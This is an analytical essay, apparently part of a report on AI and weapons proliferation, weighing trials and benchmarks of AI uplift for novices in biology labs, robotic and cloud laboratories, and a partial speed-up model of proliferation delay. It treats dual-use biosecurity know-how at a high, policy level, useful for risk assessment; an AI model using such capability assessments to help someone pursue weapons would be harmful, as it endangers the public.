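Working out why something failed is hard because different mistakes can look much the same. A loaf may come out flat because the yeast was dead, the water was too hot, the flour was weak or the baker misread the scales. An experienced baker narrows down the cause from how the dough felt and smelled. A beginner who asks an AI model has to describe the signs in words first, and will leave out whatever didn't seem important. One of Collins's laser builders could have described his whole circuit without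 mentioning the length of a wire. A good model might prompt the beginner to describe the wire or send a photograph, but the diagnosis would still depend on the beginner looking in the right place.

Even imperfect advice could save time. Suppose a failure has five equally likely causes and each remedy takes three days to try. Someone who tries them in random order needs three attempts on average, or nine days. If a model's first suggestion is right half the time, the average drops to 2.25 attempts, or just under seven days.

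Researchers have tested how much AI helps people with biology in written exams, long computer exercises and laboratory work. So far, they have usually found smaller benefits in tests that more closely resemble laboratory work.

### Written tests

The best-known written test, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the test, even on questions from their own specialities.

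The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, got a similar result with its own open-ended questions. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a model first beat human experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested could do so. In biology, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%. AI models graded the answers, and AISI says checking how well they grade remains a significant part of its work.

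Some later results cover less than they seem to. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by Beam's developer, places the model among the best on the Virology Capabilities Test. But the developer used only the 107 questions that need no images and left out the 172 that do. The omission matters because the first sign of trouble in a laboratory is often something a person sees, such as a liquid that has turned cloudy.

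Written tests also don't measure whether a beginner could notice the relevant signs and describe them in the right technical terms. Beginners find this difficult, and whoever wrote the question has already done it.

Laboratory work also requires deciding what to try next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 such decisions, taken from the records of real laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. It gave the agents the records up to each decision and marked their choices against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had done. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, but the best, GPT-6 Astra, met only 41% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra did much worse at designing mechanisms when it had to choose its own tests.

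The 41% figure may slightly understate the agents' ability, since a laboratory's actual decision is not always the only sensible one. The benchmark is also small, and each agent tried each task once.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues, most of them from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested how much AI models help the people using them, which a model's own score doesn't show. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. One group could use several frontier models from 2025, and the others had only the internet. Some tasks were questions and others involved programming, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

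Average accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI, rising from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts using only the internet scored 22%. Scores were low partly because participants had to pick every correct statement in a list and no wrong ones. The comparison is a bit unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

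AI did not help on a long virology exercise, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper removed most of AI's advantage, which would mean that AI mainly helps novices find the right source. But the result is not very reliable, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

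Zhang, Knight and colleagues also asked people how confident they were. AI users who said they were 100% sure were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without AI. In a lab, someone that sure of a wrong answer may spend days trying the wrong fix.

Writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with non-experts using only the internet. A feasible protocol is one that could work if the person following it has the necessary skill.

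### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone.

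Every participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no technical instruction. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The models' safety filters were off, so the filters did not affect the results.

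There were five tasks. Three of them, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, formed the core, because together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site published the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring very small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
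| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Four people with AI and five without completed the core tasks.

AI users did better in four of the five tasks, and the largest difference was in growing cells. Those who succeeded at growing cells also tended to do so about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. As a group, AI users did slightly worse at assembling DNA. These results are the opposite of what the tacit-knowledge argument would lead us to expect. Growing cells depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills that people usually learn from a mentor, while assembling DNA begins with a choice that someone can work out at a desk.

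The difference in growing cells is limited evidence because it comes from one task and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, with 80% succeeding with AI and 63% without. But more than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells in eight weeks, with no mentor. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Some of what beginners once learned by visiting a laboratory now seems to be available on video, with or without AI.

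### What nine completions can rule out

The P value for the main result was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. This figure is not the probability that AI is useless.

Only nine people finished, so if a fifth AI user had done so, the two groups would have had almost the same success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI having cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

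Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were far lower, so the trial was less able to detect a difference than they had intended. They calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success (raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%), and a 73% chance if AI tripled them (raising the rate to about 17%).

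The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect for these people, tasks and models, since about five in six AI users would have failed even at the top of the confidence interval. It is poor evidence against a doubling of the success rate, which would matter a great deal if many people were trying.

The researchers also looked at how far people got before they stopped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17). This is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Under a statistical model that allowed for this order, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

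Those percentages give the probability that AI had any benefit, however small, not the size of the benefit. A second model combined all five tasks and estimated that AI raises success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers fitted that model after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis. A modest benefit is still the most likely interpretation of the trial as a whole.

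The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately rather than as part of one continuous process. But a determined group could take longer than 156 hours.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller trial at first looked better for AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants had to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five used OpenAI's model o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet.

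On the first attempt, three of the AI users finished, compared with one of the others. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to finish anyway, a random split would put at least three of those four in the AI group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the AI users and three of the others had finished. The researchers tested the finished samples and found the protein in three from the AI group and two from the other group.

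Staff also helped people who were stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and accept that it was too small for statistical conclusions.

The study's observations are more useful than its scores. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a ChatGPT model with vision and voice. Its instructions often included pressing a red button that didn't exist, which the volunteers found very confusing. Switching to o1 and written instructions seemed to solve the problem, although people then complained that the long answers slowed them down. A model can give an accurate account of a procedure but be wrong about the user's particular machine, and a beginner may not realise whether the instructions or the machine is at fault.

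### Older models and bad advice

Both trials used models that are now well over a year old. One of METR's researchers helped run the Active Site trial, and METR points out that four new frontier models came out during it. Rigorous trials take months to prepare and run, but a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR suggests running a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests still predict anything about real laboratory work.

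METR thinks that capable staff are harder to find than funding. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. It cost $1.9 million, while METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. AISI says novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but its report gives no success rates and no comparison with people who had only the internet.

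*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what went wrong in the 2025 DNA task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, which required only reasoning. Of the 77 AI users, 60 requested materials. The original analysis had counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, but many had asked for wrong pieces along with the right ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used an unsuitable method.

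That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41%, about twice the 21% in the original count (12 out of 56). Much of the failure that had looked like poor lab skill could have come from bad advice, or from not getting good advice, during planning.

By a rough calculation, about 25 would have finished if all 60 had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The real figure would probably be lower, because the people who arrived at a good plan may also have been more careful workers. More than half of those with a good plan still failed.

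Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly written requests much better. This is a good reason to expect a new trial to find more uplift, but it doesn't show how much more, because people who get past one stage with better advice may be stopped by something else at the next. In the 2025 trial, only 18% of the AI users produced the virus.

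### Were people using the AI badly?

Many participants did not use the models as well as they could have. In the Active Site trial, 40% of AI users never uploaded an image, though a photograph can easily show a problem that a beginner can't describe. Between weeks two and eight, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. In the computer-based study, the models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the novices were sometimes discarding good answers.

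More practice with AI might therefore increase the benefit, and a proliferator would have more time to practise than a four-hour introduction allows. But the evidence that heavier use improves results is mixed. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. In AISI's internal studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Either pattern could have other causes. Heavy use could look useless because people who are struggling ask more questions, or effective because diligent people may both ask more and work better.

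Sending more photographs would help only if the models interpret them correctly. AISI tested this with image questions based on problems a novice would face, and in mid-2025 models beat human experts for the first time. Yet *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) found that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of models' wrong answers on questions that are easy for people. Letting a model reason for longer helped far less with these than with text.

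The two results are compatible. AISI's questions were hard for people, with experts scoring between 42% and 64%, so a model could do well by knowing more about what an image might mean. Kelly and colleagues' questions needed little knowledge, so a model that misread the picture could not make up for the mistake with knowledge. The best models answered 96% to 98% of these questions correctly on a single try, so errors are now uncommon. But their accuracy fell to 86% when they had to answer every repeat and close variant of a question correctly, and troubleshooting can require looking dozens of times.

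Laboratory images are often less clear than those in tests. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026), OpenAI warns that earlier benchmarks used charts and images chosen for scientific papers, and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. It therefore built a set of 100 routine tasks that use raw laboratory data.

### Novices or experts

Some critics think these trials study the wrong people. A state would not staff its programme with undergraduates new to lab work, and a private group would look for members with some scientific training. Trained people can spot a wrong answer, ask a useful follow-up question and carry out the advice. On this view, they will reach a dangerous level of ability first, and warnings from trials with novices will come too late.

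The Active Site results give this some support. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about four people in the trial would be expected to do both. Nine did, and they had also learned to grow cells. The numbers are small, but they suggest a few unusually capable people accounted for most of the completions. A weapons programme would select people like that, so the average participant is a poor guide to what such a programme could do.

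It also makes sense to study novices, because they far outnumber experts. If AI could make them competent, the number of people able to attempt something dangerous would rise sharply, which is the concern behind the strong version of the argument that AI will speed the spread of these weapons. Experts may also gain less from AI, since they already know much of what they could learn from a model.

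*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that novices need less skill than sceptics assume. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, it argues that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection. The trial partly supports this, because so many beginners learned to grow cells. But only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks, in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. This suggests that a series of fairly basic skills can still be hard for one person to master in eight weeks.

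The most relevant people for a state's programme fall between novices and experts, such as a good engineer or scientist who has to work in an unfamiliar field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that experts may use AI to help them work in neighbouring fields, and says that how much AI helps may depend on what users already know. Bajema and Zarka's specialists likewise expected the largest gains for people with scientific training but no weapons experience.

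The trial can't settle whether AI advice can replace hands-on experience. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that how much AI helped depended on participants' biology experience, but all the participants were novices, so the range of experience was narrow.

There appears to be no published laboratory trial of AI advice with trained scientists. METR explains that such trials are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. As indirect evidence, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This suggests that AI advice has limits in the laboratory even for experts. But people who already run their own experiments don't have the most to gain from advice,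 and a scientist moving into a new field might get much more help.

### From growing cells to making parts

All the bench evidence so far comes from biology, while the main chokepoint for nuclear weapons is engineering and industrial production. Some differences should make AI advice more useful in a workshop than in a biology lab. Living cells vary and take days to show that something is wrong. A machinist can measure a finished shaft within minutes, find that it is a tenth of a millimetre too wide, and give a model that number, which describes the fault much better than "the cells look unhealthy" does.

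Other differences point the opposite way. Cells are cheap to replace, but a beginner who ruins a large metal part has lost costly material and perhaps days of machine time. The advice must also fit the particular machine, its wear and its tools. An error like the imaginary red button would do the most harm here. Some faults show up as a sound, a smell or a vibration through the handle, and a novice may not notice them or know that they matter. Faults are even harder to diagnose in a whole plant, because a fault in one machine can cause symptoms in another.

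A trial could measure the net effect of these differences. Researchers might ask 150 people with no workshop experience to make and assemble a small water pump, give half of them access to AI, then run every pump for several hundred hours and count the failures. A second group of engineers from other fields would show how much AI helps people more like those a state would employ.

No published trial like this appears to exist for machining, welding or running a production process. Active Site suggests that future trials could test PhD students and chemical synthesis, which would cover trained people and a second science but not metalwork.

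## What robotic laboratories can and cannot take over

In the Active Site trial, beginners with AI advice still had to do the laboratory work by hand, and most failed. A robotic laboratory could avoid that problem by having machines do the physical work. Machines can already do much of this work in some kinds of experiment, but so far only in laboratories that skilled people have built, stocked and kept running.

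### The closed loop

Suppose a company wants a glue that sets quickly and holds well. It has ten possible ingredients and wants to try every combination of them at three strengths each, which makes 59,049 recipes. A machine that tested 300 recipes a day would need more than six months to try them all.

In a closed loop, an AI model chooses the first 300 recipes. Robots mix them, glue test strips together and pull them apart, while an instrument records the force. The model then uses the results to choose the next 300. If the strongest glues share an ingredient, the next batch can focus on recipes that contain it, so the company might find a good recipe after a few thousand tests.

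This works only if machines can make every change the model suggests and measure what the company cares about. Machines can easily measure a glue's strength, but the company could not use the same loop to find a glue that carpenters enjoy working with, because machines can't measure that.

The loop can also go wrong when different failures look alike. A joint may fail because the recipe was bad or because a nozzle was clogged. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), points out that a single score can't show whether an experiment was badly chosen or badly executed. If the model attributes a nozzle failure to the recipe, it will avoid a good recipe in later batches.

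### Four kinds of automation

People use "robotic laboratory" for several quite different things:

- Fixed automation repeats steps that a person has programmed. A liquid-handling robot can fill hundreds of tiny wells accurately, but a person decides what goes into them.
- Remotely operated commercial laboratories, often called cloud laboratories, sell the use of automated equipment. Customers send instructions over the internet, and the operator's staff look after the machines.
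- AI-directed laboratories, also called self-driving laboratories, use a closed loop in which AI chooses the next experiments.
- General-purpose robots are meant to use ordinary tools and take on unfamiliar jobs, as a human technician does.

One laboratory can belong to more than one of these groups. A cloud laboratory becomes AI-directed when its customer is an AI model.

General-purpose robots would matter most for weapons proliferation, because they could work in buildings not designed for them. The evidence about them is also the hardest to interpret. Xu and colleagues note that developers judge these robots mainly on whether they complete a task, rather than on whether the experiment gives a valid result. A robot that puts a vial in the right rack has completed its task, even if it spilled some of the contents on the way.

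### What the machines did and what people did

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, ran a large-scale closed loop by connecting OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). They wanted to make protein more cheaply by a method that uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Their test protein glows green, so an instrument could estimate the yield from the brightness.

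GPT-5 designed plates of several hundred small reactions. A program rejected designs that the equipment could not carry out, and other software turned the rest into instructions for the machines. Robot arms moved the plates between instruments that added the liquids, kept the reactions warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured their glow. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round.

The laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes in six months. The best one made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and its yield was 27% higher. The researchers found serious mistakes by GPT-5 that had got past the automatic check on only two of 480 plates. One of those plates contained little besides sugar because GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly.

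Ginkgo's staff still prepared and loaded the materials, and they wrote all the instructions that told the machines how to carry out each kind of step. In the first round, repeats of the same recipe often gave very different yields. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes, but it was the staff who changed the stock solutions, some of which were forming solids or were hard to dispense accurately, and tested them by hand. They also bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. The $422 figure itself comes from small tubes that people filled by hand. The paper lists more than 40 authors who worked at Ginkgo.

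It is hard to say how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. The bacterial extract and the DNA accounted for over 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, and Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed both at lower amounts than that recipe used. By a rough calculation from the published figures, those lower amounts alone would have cut the cost to about $560 a gram at the same yield, accounting for half of the total saving. The rest came from a higher yield and lower spending on the other ingredients.

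GPT-5's recipes and the staff's work both contributed to the higher yield. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, more data and the paper describing the earlier record. They had also just improved the extract and the DNA, so the experiment can't separate these effects. The recipes were partly specific to the green protein. When the researchers tried one of the best on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six.

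A materials laboratory at Berkeley works with powders that are harder to handle because moisture in the air can spoil them. Its system, described in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), has two robot arms and five workstations inside a sealed box filled with nitrogen. AI agents based on GPT-5 proposed new materials for solid batteries, and the robots weighed, mixed, heated and ground the powders. The laboratory made and tested 352 samples.

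Of the first 75 samples that the agents proposed, one (1.33%) conducted well and had the right crystal structure, compared with four (5.33%) of the last 75. This is weak evidence that the agents learned, because even if they had learned nothing, at least four of the five successes would fall in the later group about 18% of the time by chance. The project is much better evidence that robots can handle difficult powders hundreds of times.

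People sealed the samples under plastic film and took them out of the box for X-ray tests. They also helped with the electrical measurements, and sometimes had to reach in through gloves built into the walls. The designers had planned for this and placed most of the equipment within reach along the sides. Fei and colleagues say they could have automated the whole process, but left some steps to people for reasons of cost, robustness and flexibility. If a well-equipped university laboratory finds people cheaper and more reliable for some steps, a weapons programme may well find the same.

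People also have to judge what the machines have made. An earlier Berkeley system, A-Lab, had reported making dozens of new materials. According to *MatOS* (2026), a paper on software for materials research, a correction published this year concerned how the laboratory had identified its products and whether they were new. It took an independent check to find out which results held up, and Xu and colleagues report that the correction upheld 36 of 40 successes and left four inconclusive.

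In OpenAI's protein work of November 2026, AI designed the proteins and an outside laboratory did the physical work. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The main test was whether small new proteins would attach to their targets, five human proteins that matter in medicine. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that 35 of 322 designs, or about 11%, attached. One target accounted for 18 of the successes and another for only one.

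GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but specialised biology models filled in the sequences and chose which candidates to test. OpenAI's partner Onava then made the proteins and tested whether they attached. The paper gives no data on how strongly the proteins attached or whether they would work as medicines.

The 11% hit rate is good for a general-purpose model but not a record. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares it with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because hit rates depend heavily on the target, as OpenAI's results show.

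*Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes a similar project that Anthropic had published in August. Its Claude models designed the proteins using existing specialised tools. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 attached to their targets. Neither AI company needed its own staff to be skilled at laboratory work, because each could get that skill from another company.

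### Skill that can be bought or rented

The main reason to think robotic laboratories could shorten the access lag is that a machine can supply skill its user lacks. People who buy a machine that dispenses liquids accurately get that accuracy without years of practice, just as people who buy a finished laser don't have to know how long the wire inside should be. Customers of cloud laboratories don't even have to buy the machines.

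Robotic laboratories can also make more attempts. OpenAI argues in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science, and that autonomous laboratories are built to remove that bottleneck. A team that can run thousands of trials may find a working process even if nobody on it has a feel for the material.

A closed loop might even make tacit knowledge explicit. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run 18 experiments growing thin films of a common battery material. The agents kept a written explanation of the process and tested it by trying conditions they expected to fail as well as ones they expected to work. They found that the best films grew only within a 40-degree temperature range. A technician might learn such a range through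 practice and never write it down, whereas the agents produced an account anyone could read. But this was a single campaign with one material, on equipment that specialists had already automated.

Bajema and Zarka take the opposing view, that automation creates new needs for tacit knowledge instead of eliminating the old ones. In the Ginkgo project, for example, nobody had to measure out thousands of tiny reactions by hand, but somebody had to know how to investigate when the machines gave inconsistent results. That skill comes from working with such machines, so a newcomer who bought the same equipment would not have it.

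Both sides seem right about part of the problem. Automation reduces the need for people with manual laboratory skills but increases the need for people who can set up and maintain the machines and check their results. This suits a state that can hire a dozen automation engineers much better than a small group, which would be replacing skills that many biology graduates have with rarer ones. The specialists whom Bajema and Zarka surveyed likewise saw automation as a major help in scaling up biological production, especially for proliferators with ample resources.

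The objection is weaker when the equipment is rented, because the operator's staff supply the new skills. But the work then takes place in the operator's laboratory, where the operator can see it.

People's scientific judgement may also remain useful once the machines are running. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (Cornell University, 2026) found in simulated tests that human advice could make an automated search for materials significantly more efficient. Better AI models may reduce this advantage, because the advice concerns what to try next, not how to handle the equipment.

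### Biology, chemistry and heavy fabrication

Automation has gone furthest in biology, largely because many experiments consist of moving small amounts of liquid between standard plates, which lets the same machines serve many projects. Even here, Bajema and Zarka say that biosafety requirements and the variability of living things limit how much cloud laboratories and automated equipment lower the barriers. The Ginkgo project avoided some of that variability by running its reactions without living cells.

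*Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026), a review, describes two impressive demonstrations in chemistry. In one, an AI agent sent instructions to IBM's cloud-connected chemistry platform. In the other, robots carried out a 19-step procedure to study materials for large batteries. But Bajema and Zarka judge that automated chemical synthesis lags behind biology, because reaction conditions are complex and safety requirements keep people involved. Their specialists thought AI and robots could help to control reactors and automate production tasks, but that it was an overstatement to say they could automate most stages.

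Automation is further behind in heavy fabrication, at least for one-off jobs. Car factories have used welding robots for decades, but those robots repeat the same welds on the same parts, which engineers make sure arrive in the same position. Someone building a single large steel tank for a brewery has to lift and align heavy plates, adjust for small errors in their shape, weld them and inspect the joints. A robot programmed for that tank may be of little use for a different one.

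The closed loop also works poorly for heavy manufacturing, because it depends on failures being cheap. Ginkgo's laboratory produced almost 150,000 measurements, but the reactions were so small that all of them together would have filled about three litres. A tank maker can't afford to ruin thousands of tanks to learn how to build one. Simulation can replace some trials, and a workshop can practise welds on scrap metal, but neither provides thousands of complete attempts.

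For nuclear weapons, this means automation helps least near the main chokepoint, the production of fissile material. Bajema and Zarka's specialists expected robotics and 3D printing to improve nuclear manufacturing only incrementally, mostly for non-nuclear components, and were sceptical about the most specialised parts.

### The laboratory as a chokepoint

An automated laboratory can itself be a chokepoint because it needs specialised instruments, spare parts, software updates and engineers who know the machines. Export controls can cover the most sensitive equipment, and manufacturers can ask who is buying it and stop servicing it if they learn of misuse. An open-weight model no longer depends on its supplier once someone has downloaded it.

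Cloud laboratories offer even more control, because the operator keeps the machines and handles the materials. In the Ginkgo project, the staff decided which ingredients GPT-5 could use and what it could do with the equipment. They set these limits to make the experiments work, but an operator can also set limits for security.

Operators can also screen customers, checking that they are who they say they are and have a legitimate reason for the work, and that the work itself is not dangerous. Bajema and Zarka's specialists thought that existing screening and the continuing need for hands-on skill limit how much a proliferator could gain from such services.

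Moving skill from people into rented machines could make some proliferation easier to prevent. A skilled technician can work in any suitable room, but a cloud laboratory's operator can refuse a customer. This protection depends on operators applying similar standards and having staff who can recognise a worrying request. It also does little against a state that builds its own laboratory. If capable robots become cheap and common, governments will find them as hard to control as ordinary machine tools.

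### Measurable advances in robotics

Little has been published about how much human labour these projects used. Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials, but do not report the hours worked or the number of repairs. A useful measure would be the hours of skilled work per hundred valid experiments, including time spent setting up and repairing the laboratory. If that number fell steeply while the experiments became more varied, robots would be replacing skilled work, not just shifting it to the maintenance team.

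Researchers could test Bajema and Zarka's objection by giving standard robotic laboratories to teams of competent scientists who had never worked with automation. Each team would have to install its laboratory, reproduce a known civilian result and keep the equipment running for several months, with AI advice but no visits from the manufacturer. If most teams succeeded, it would show that the new tacit knowledge automation requires is no longer much of a barrier.

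The important measure for general-purpose robots is how often they complete an entire unfamiliar procedure. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time but can't correct its mistakes will complete a 40-step procedure only about 45% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 96% of the time. Xu and colleagues propose counting actions, valid experiments and confirmed findings separately, so that nobody mistakes a high score for moving objects for scientific success. They also consider work that depends on touch and force an unsolved problem, so progress there would be especially informative.

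Success in a laboratory would be little evidence that robots could help make nuclear weapons, because for that they would have to work well in a workshop. A test might require them to build a large civilian pump from unfamiliar drawings, correct their own errors, pass an independent inspection and repair the pump after a year of use. Cost would matter too, since a robot that needs a team of engineers beside it saves a proliferator little.

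## How much of the delay is left when the thinking is fast

AI is speeding up reading, planning and calculation far more than work in laboratories and workshops. How much time this saves depends on how much of a project's time goes to each kind of work. People who agree about AI can therefore still disagree about proliferation if they estimate that split differently.

### The partial speed-up formula

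Suppose the access lag is L years, and AI can do a share s of the work k times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the new lag is:

L × (1 − s + s/k)

In a hypothetical ten-year lag, if thinking accounts for 40% of the time and AI makes it ten times faster, those four years shrink to 0.4 and the other six remain, for a total of 6.4 years. If thinking accounts for 80%, the total is 2.8 years.

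| Speed of the thinking | New lag if s = 0.4 | New lag if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 8.0 years | 6.0 years |
| Ten times as fast | 6.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Instant | 6.0 years | 2.0 years |

Once thinking is ten times faster, making it faster still saves little time. With s at 0.4, going from a tenfold speedup to instant thinking saves another 0.4 years, whereas keeping the tenfold speedup and raising s to 0.5 saves 0.9 years.

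The dispute is mainly about s. People who expect acceleration think a shortage of expertise explains most of the lag, so they should put s high. Sceptics attribute most of it to materials, plants and hands-on practice. In this example, the two sides could agree about how good AI will become and their forecasts could still differ by almost four years. If AI only doubled the speed of thinking, the gap would be two years, so the disagreement matters more as AI improves.

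Computer engineers call this reasoning Amdahl's law. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) gives the original version, in which s is the share of a program that several processors can work on at once and k is the number of processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to people working with AI and discusses a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. By the formula, even compressing it into 10 years, a tenfold speed-up, requires AI to accelerate at least 90% of the work.

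Liang also argues that AI helps much more with using existing knowledge than with research at the frontier. That favours proliferators, who mostly want technologies that other people mastered decades ago. But adapting an old technology to local factories and suppliers involves new problems. Liang's model also covers only mental effort, not physical steps such as running experiments and shipping goods.

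### What can happen to the other years

The formula holds only if everything outside s stays fixed and jobs are done one after another, but jobs often overlap. Suppose a brewery needs one year to develop a recipe and two years to build its plant. If the recipe has to come first, developing it ten times faster cuts the time to opening from three years to 2.1. If both jobs start on the same day, the brewery opens after two years with or without the speedup.

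The formula can also understate the saving, because better thinking reduces physical work. In the example with s at 0.4, suppose that three of the six physical years go to failed trials. If AI's advice prevented half of those failures, the lag would fall to 4.9 years instead of 6.4. Fewer failures also save material. A foundry that gets a sound casting after five attempts instead of ten melts half as much metal. Where the material is itself the chokepoint, saving it could matter more than saving time.

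Simulation is one way to avoid failed trials. A validated simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone tests them physically, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper (DeBardeleben, 2026). But validation requires real-world measurements, and a newcomer has few of its own.

Machines may speed up the physical work as well. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) reviewed reported speed-ups for nine biomedical research tasks, only one of which, carrying out the experiment, is physical. They estimate that current AI could make research about twice as fast, and that future AI could make mental tasks up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster.

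If four of the ten years were spent on thinking, four on hands-on work and two on waiting that nobody can shorten, the upper figure of 100 times faster thinking would reduce the total to about six years. Adding the upper figure of 25 times faster hands-on work would reduce it to 2.2 years, nearly all of it waiting. Once thinking is fast enough, better robots would therefore save much more time than further improvements in reasoning.

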